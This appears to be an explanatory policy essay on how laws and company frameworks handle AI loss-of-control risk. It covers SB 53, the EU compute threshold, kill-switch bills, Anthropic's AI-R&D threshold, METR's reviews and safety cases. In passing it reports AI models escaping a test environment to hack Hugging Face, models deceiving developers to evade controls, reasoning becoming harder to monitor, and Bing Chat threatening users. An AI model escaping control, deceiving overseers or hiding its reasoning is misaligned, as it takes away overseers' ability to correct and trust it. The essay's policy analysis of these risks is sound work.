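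SB 53 is narrower overall but closer to the theory on loss of control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which lists a model evading control as a separate route to catastrophe, alongside weapons and crimes it commits without human supervision. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. These duties apply before anything has gone wrong, which is when precautions matter according to the theory. However, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check them.

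SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or "evading" it. Companies fill much of that gap, because the law requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026. It has a "Loss of Control" category, and OpenAI promises in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released three models over the following months without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that this broke the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

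The theory starts with the ability to shut a model down, and SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to do this fully. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 so that developers would at least have to disclose whether they could still shut their models down in a critical incident. SB 53 as enacted does not include this in its list of required disclosures.

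### Warning before or after the harm

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes incident reports as a way for governments to learn of incidents early and "intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". Under the theory, early warning is especially important because a capable agent with a bad goal may cause no harm until it can cause a great deal.

SB 53's loss-of-control clause is of limited use because it applies only after someone has died or been injured. If a frontier model running a laboratory robot went out of control and broke a technician's finger, the developer would have 15 days to report it, but the clause would not apply if a model copied itself to servers abroad and hurt nobody. A model that escaped and stole $900 million without injuring anyone would probably fall outside all the clauses that depend on harm. Tech Policy Press'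 *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* calls the incident definition "unprecedented and a high bar". The definition also limits whistleblower protections, which cover only employees who work on such incidents.

One reason to require an injury is that it is easy to verify. Another is that without some threshold, companies might have to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, which could overwhelm a state office with few specialists. But the "death or bodily injury" requirement selects incidents by their consequences, which are a poor guide to how serious a failure of control was.

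The deception clause preserves much more of the warning. It applies even if no one is harmed, as long as a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". But the developer must notice the deception and judge how far it raises the risk, and a company has obvious reasons to judge leniently. The clause does not cover an escape that involves no deceit, or deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason to stop looking for deception, but it also excludes much of the best evidence.

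The Hugging Face hack was an early test of these clauses. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The loss-of-control clause could not apply without an injury. The deception clause comes closer to applying, since the models subverted OpenAI's controls in an evaluation that was probably not designed to make them do so. But breaking out of a test environment is not obviously deception, and someone would also have to show that the break-in materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

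Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. He has a point about this case. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack seems to fit, although OpenAI could still have argued about how much it raised the risk of mass casualties. The EU's Code also covers escapes better than the narrower law does. Its signatories commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if nobody has been hurt.

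In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, noted that smaller competitors might struggle to afford this. That could well be part of the appeal for OpenAI, but monitoring would still address the gap that the hack exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53's first year, likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

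LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards. Lawsuits can punish companies after an AI escapes, but they are a slow way for governments to find out about escapes.

### How Congress words it

By late 2026 federal politicians were using the term more loosely than California law does. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter did not limit such incidents to those that injure people. Senator Adam Schiff of California similarly wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that developers were losing control of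 "rogue collusive AI agents", and called it "science fiction come to life".

Some proposed laws concern the ability to intervene. A Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after Fortune reported the Hugging Face hack. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's office explains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

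This restores the requirement that California dropped, and an inspector could check it fairly easily, but it addresses only half of the theory. Omohundro assumed that the chess robot had an off switch and worried that the robot would have a reason to stop anyone from using it. A useful inspection would therefore have to test whether the switch works on a system that might interfere with it.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that follows California's SB 53, with nearly the same thresholds and risk categories. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The government could act before anyone is hurt, but it would first have to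 show that an escape could cause a disaster of that size. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more serious proposals, none of which Congress has passed. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how they would use it:

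- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally.

Testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face hack began inside OpenAI, before a rule that applies only at release would have taken effect. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability would not depend on whether the model had a goal or deceived anyone, so it avoids the hardest questions in the theory, but it takes effect after the harm.

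The draft's most distinctive power would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This power is closer to the proposal by Cohen and colleagues than anything in California or EU law, because the government could restrict what companies build without waiting for an incident or a failed test. Officials would decide whether to use it, and would have to specify a level of oversight and find a way to measure it. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect after 18 months.

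## What happens when a rule depends on something hard to measure?

No test measures how likely an AI model is to escape its developer's control. Officials who want to regulate that risk have to base the rule on something measurable that correlates with it. The rule is then only as good as that correlation, which can weaken as the technology changes.

### From a property to a check

Drink-driving law, for example, aims to prevent impaired driving, but police can't measure impairment reliably at the roadside. The law therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property a rule is about. The proxy is the concentration of alcohol in the blood, and many countries set the threshold at 0.05%. Anyone above the threshold must not drive, and police check drivers with a breath test.

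An enforceable duty for AI developers needs the same five parts. Here they are for a rule in EU law and a rule in the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic:

| | EU rule for general-purpose models | Anthropic's rule on AI-accelerated research |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | AI speeding up AI development so much that people may lose track of it |
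| Proxy | Arithmetic operations used in training | How fast capabilities improve |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | Twice the baseline rate |
| Required action | Notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents | More internal monitoring, security research and alignment testing |
| Check | Oversight by the EU's AI Office | Anthropic's own determination, with some outside review |

Blood alcohol is an imperfect proxy for impairment, since some people drive badly at 0.03%. But it is easy to measure, and its link to impairment doesn't change from year to year. AI has no proxy this good. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. The rate of progress is closer to what people worry about, but it is very hard to measure.

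Setting the threshold is also risky. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. When they didn't know where the tipping point was, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies don't know where their tipping points are either, though the experiments were about climate.

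### Laws that assumed methods nobody had

Governments have sometimes written AI rules before anyone knew how to carry out the checks they required. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the research of the time and found that many of the necessary techniques were "either underdeveloped or non-existent".

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols, but for many risks no evaluation existed, and for others it was unclear how far to trust the results. Both the EU and the United States required developers to report large training runs, but outsiders could not verify whether someone was training a large model. The Act also called for training data with suitable statistical properties to limit bias, although researchers had not agreed on how to define fairness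 in technical terms. Chinese rules required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy". Developers could push a model towards certain values, but no method ensured that it always followed them.

Reuel and colleagues also worried about the people doing the checking, and gave an example from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX. They classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny before two of the planes crashed. Other causes contributed, including pressure from industry, but the engineers' error was putting the software in the wrong risk tier, and AI regulators also have to decide which tier a system belongs in.

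The American executive order in the comparison is no longer in force, and some of the gaps have narrowed since 2024. Evaluators now have better shared tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was also releasing parts of the software behind its own evaluations. Safeguards are stronger too. The UK government reports that its testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, and that this rose to several hours between model generations. But the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

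In 2024, few outside organisations could examine a developer's work in any depth. By 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR was able to spend eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic, as Lorica describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Better tools make evaluations easier to run, but they don't show that a test measures the right thing, and none of the loss-of-control studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored high on real use. The EU still relies on developers to report when a model crosses its compute threshold. Expertise is also in short supply. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

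### Duties that waited for standards

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets into a school or how a court handles a case. Its requirements are broad. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out what that means in practice. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without those standards, companies and inspectors each have to guess what "appropriate" means.

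The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards were not ready, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

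The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took only about nine months to draft. The drafters had an easier job in one respect, because they could leave some of the hardest measurements to the companies by letting each one choose and justify its own risk tiers. A standards committee that has to define accuracy for a medical device or a hiring system can't do this. Standards bodies also depend heavily on volunteers from the industry they are writing for. Reuel and colleagues warn that this dependence matters more when a standard sets a company's legal duties than when it makes two devices compatible.

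Delay also means that the measures may no longer fit the technology when they arrive. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor proxies for the performance of an AI agent, which is a system that takes actions over time with little supervision. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. An improved version later lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a PlayStation.

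A test that scores one answer at a time could easily miss this kind of failure, because the losses came from a long run of decisions and from customers who learned to exploit them. The extra time could help if the committees use it to cover agents. If they don't, companies will be certain how to comply with a test that gives regulators little information.

### Counting operations

The EU's compute threshold needs no standard of this kind, because anyone with the right figures can work it out. It counts the floating point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, used to train a model. A common approximation is

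training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training uses each parameter in about six operations per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

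which is 63% of the EU's line of 10²⁵. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens uses

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the line. The law presumes that the larger model poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The developer of the smaller one would face the same duties if it trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15.

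Training computation can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Many models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model needs, although the larger model may well be more capable. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, which doesn't count as training computation. The code of practice partly makes up for this by letting companies use computation at the time of answering, among other things, as a trigger for extra tests, but only companies already covered by the rules have to run them.

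The chairs of the drafting group complained instead that the threshold could soon cover too many models. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed, but the chairs cite estimates that hundreds will within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier by then. A small company could end up with duties designed for OpenAI and Google.

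The first figure counts companies, while the second counts models. If 15 companies each had ten models above the threshold, the rules would cover 150 models but only 15 companies. Hundreds of models therefore need not mean hundreds of regulated companies, though the complaint still holds, because cheaper computing will probably bring in new companies too.

The chairs suggest raising the compute threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, considering thresholds based partly on capability, or announcing that enforcement will concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. A capability threshold would be closer to what the law is about, but capability is hard to measure, a problem the compute threshold avoids. Officials also can't test a model before it exists. A compute threshold can apply early because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training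 begins. This is an advantage for anyone who worries, as Cohen and colleagues do, about dangerous systems that behave well in tests.

There is also a case for leaving the threshold alone. Training methods improve, so a model that just crosses it in 2027 will probably be more capable than one that just crossed it in 2024. If the danger lies in what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon, it remains when better models appear, which is a reason to regulate every model with that ability, even if there are hundreds. If the danger lies in new abilities that nobody has studied, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. The Act's definition favours the second view, so the chairs have the better legal argument. Their most useful proposal seems to be a quick way to contest the presumption, because it would keep a simple early trigger and let companies with ordinary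 models out.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. If something like this happens, models could improve faster than people can test them or write rules for them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold based on this idea.

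Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times. Under the October 2024 version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, a model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, defined as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024, in a single year. A later wording could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which capabilities improve or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

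These are very different thresholds, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. In her model, capabilities depend on training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

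Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range is about 4 to 9 times, and she raises it to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. These assumptions are rough, but a threshold based on doubling productivity would still be reached long before one based on doubling progress.

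The current policy counts a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists the other conditions. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

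METR tried to measure this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

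- Since October 2025 scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 2 to the power of 0.8). The policy only requires automation to account for a substantial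 part of the acceleration, though 1.7 would be too little if AI had to double progress by itself. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which bears on the last condition.

The estimates are good evidence that progress has sped up considerably, but they are too imprecise to show whether the speedup has passed a factor of two. With a breath test this imprecise, a reading of 0.05% could mean a true level anywhere from 0.03% to 0.07%.

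In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's commitments therefore depended on a difference between 1.97 and 2 that nobody can measure in data like these.

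On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for the model Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's general direction rather than a single model.

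A company that waits for a benchmark to show faster progress will act late, because researchers will already have built the faster-improving models. It therefore makes sense to act on expectations. Zinner reports that in late October Anthropic warned investors it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened.

A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also removed much of the relevant evidence from METR's public assessment. Outsiders have less reason for suspicion in this case because the company declared that it had crossed its own threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid its duties could use the same flexibility to forecast slower progress.

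The required action is the weakest part of the rule. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans security research, alignment testing and further risk reports. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It remains free to pause development, but the threshold doesn't oblige it to, so even a perfect measurement would have triggered closer monitoring rather than a slowdown.

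### Measures that wear out

Some measures work when a rule is new and then stop working. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have people or other models read it for signs of trouble. This is one of the few ways to see why a model did something. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

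Suppose a rule required companies to monitor models' written reasoning and report how often they found something alarming. If the number fell, the regulator could not tell from it whether models were behaving better or their reasoning was revealing less. A model can come to depend less on written reasoning as it becomes more capable, even if nobody intends it to hide anything. Alcohol tests don't have this problem, because people can't learn to give a lower reading while staying just as drunk.

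The institute's staff had already raised the wider problem in May. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with experts to examine how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that developers need oversight to test a model's tendencies before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents. Rules that rely on any of these activities become weaker as oversight gets harder.

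A measure can also become less accurate because people's behavior changes. METR (2026) has studied how much AI speeds up software developers, which requires comparing work done with and without AI. As developers came to expect more from AI, the study increasingly missed the tasks where they thought it would help most, as well as some of the keenest AI users. METR's estimate was therefore probably too low, and METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves. Lower pay in the second round may have contributed, but METR thinks rising expectations were the main cause. A regulator using this measure would have been most likely to underestimate AI's effect when that effect was growing.

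Once models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, further improvement hardly changes their scores. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate for Anthropic could be wrong.

Regulators can replace a measure that no longer works if they notice in time. The chairs of the EU's drafting group recommended reviewing the safety chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Two years is a long time for measures like these. Regulators could keep the duty fixed for that long, since predictable rules are valuable to companies, and update the tests behind it more often.

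### Asking for an argument instead of a number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required them. With a threshold, the regulator chooses a measure in advance and the company shows whether its system is above or below the threshold. A safety case instead requires the company to explain why the system is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation.

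For loss of control, the main claim might be that using a model inside the company will not lead to a catastrophe. Control fails only when the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues describe all hold, so a developer can support the claim by ruling out any one of them. It could show that the model lacks the ability to undermine control, lacks the tendency to do so, or would be stopped by restrictions on its access. Each of these needs evidence, such as evaluations or testers' attempts to get round the restrictions. If one kind of evidence stops being reliable, the developer can use another, which it couldn't do under a rule tied to a single test.

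Anthropic's thresholds were becoming hard to apply. Under an earlier version of its policy, if a model crossed a certain research threshold, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore chose to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Anthropic had argued in an earlier pilot report that the risk from two older models was "very low but not negligible", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument from outside.

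METR's later work shows what can go wrong. In 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

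This supports outside review, because METR found faults that someone reading only the conclusion would have missed. It also shows that a company can reach the right answer with a poor argument. A regulator who saw only that argument might have rejected a model that was safe in this respect.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but not whether AI could greatly speed it up before then. By the autumn METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, even though AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. The company that wants to use a model usually writes the safety case, which covers only the dangers its writer thinks of.

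Safety cases also don't remove the need for measurement. If developers can't trust a test of whether a model tends to deceive them, including the result in a safety case doesn't make it more reliable. Much of the evidence may be private as well. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and the staff survey. Someone still has to decide how convincing an argument must be. The EU's code leaves much of this to companies, which write their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them to the AI Office.

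A regulator could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which companies must write a safety case. The threshold would then only have to be roughly right, because crossing it would start an examination without deciding its result. The examination would need people who understand the models well enough to notice what a company has left out. Reading a compute figure takes one official a few minutes, while METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company.

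## How much evidence should a rule wait for?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach to AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats both statements as part of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". Supporters of this approach want governments to avoid heavy commitments until they have compelling evidence, but for loss of control, the most compelling evidence would be the disaster itself.

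Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Evidence is scarce partly because scientists can't yet predict or explain much of what models do, and partly because companies keep much of what they learn to themselves.

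By the end of 2025 there was robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity problems. The evidence on risks from future capabilities came from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy in their report, and its contributors disagree about what to do. Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor helped write the report, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

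### Why waiting may not produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will keep neglecting the same risks. One source of bias is that companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could learn little from it.

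A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 39% (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

Industries facing regulation have often exploited gaps in the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted doubt and called for more research. They also quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and print his words beside the Lofgren letter to show how alike the two sound. The likeness shows that the argument for waiting for evidence is easy to misuse, but the argument could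 still be right about AI. Tobacco companies disputed harms that researchers had already documented. Researchers have no comparable data on loss of control, though AI companies may hold some.

Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

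They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering frontier models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, documenting shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since covered several.

Most of these rules make companies write things down, which lawyers often advise them not to do, because an engineer's email about a dangerous design can help make the company lose a lawsuit years later. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare one developer's documents with another's, writing nothing down is no longer the safe choice.

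Companies might object that paperwork leads to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are less convincing about the burden on companies. They call the harm from registering too many models "practically negligible", which seems right if a company only has to fill in a form, but an independent risk assessment can take a team of specialists months.

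### What a high standard is for

Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy". Restrictions are expensive, and a government that misjudges a risk may restrict the wrong thing.

Supporters of this view therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools. If a search engine gives a novice the same help with a biological weapon as a chatbot does, restricting the chatbot achieves little. Regulating the companies that sell biological materials might work better, because it would also stop people who don't use AI.

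A high standard of evidence can require different kinds of proof in different fields. Health officials usually want trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Supporters of evidence-based policy also like if-then rules, because people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still agree on what to do once it does.

Casper and colleagues complained that the 2024 article set vague milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, which others could use as an excuse for delay. They also pointed out that five of its authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Since then, Bommasani and other supporters have backed more specific measures, including tests before release, public disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Both sides now want rules that produce information,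 and they disagree mainly about restrictions.

The idea of marginal risk is hard to apply to loss of control. A chatbot's advice on weapons can be compared with a search engine's, but a model that evades its developer has few precedents, though computer worms may be one. Almost all of the risk would be new, so comparing the model with existing technology wouldn't help anyone estimate the size of that risk.

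### A calculation that depends on one number

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. On average it saves

½ × p × $1,000 billion = p × $500 billion

a year. This is more than $2 billion if p is above 2/500, or 0.4%.

| Yearly chance without the rule | Average yearly saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.05 billion | −$1.95 billion |
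| 0.4% | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $48 billion |

If expert estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, whether the rule is worth having depends on which estimate is used, even if everyone accepts the other figures. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 5%, which strongly favours the rule. Their geometric average, which treats a tenfold error in either direction alike, is 0.32%, which counts against it.

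In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters usually rely on past cases, as insurers do when they look up the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Sometimes forecasters can use a theory instead. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. Nobody has such a model for technology and politics, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgment.

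Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

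A forecaster's good record on other questions may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, here 0.01, the better forecaster's average lead is roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. The noise in an average of N scores is proportional to 1/√N, so detecting the lead takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

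This habit could change the conclusion in the example above. If the true chance is 0.01% and the second forecaster says 1%, the rule appears to gain $3 billion a year but actually loses almost $2 billion.

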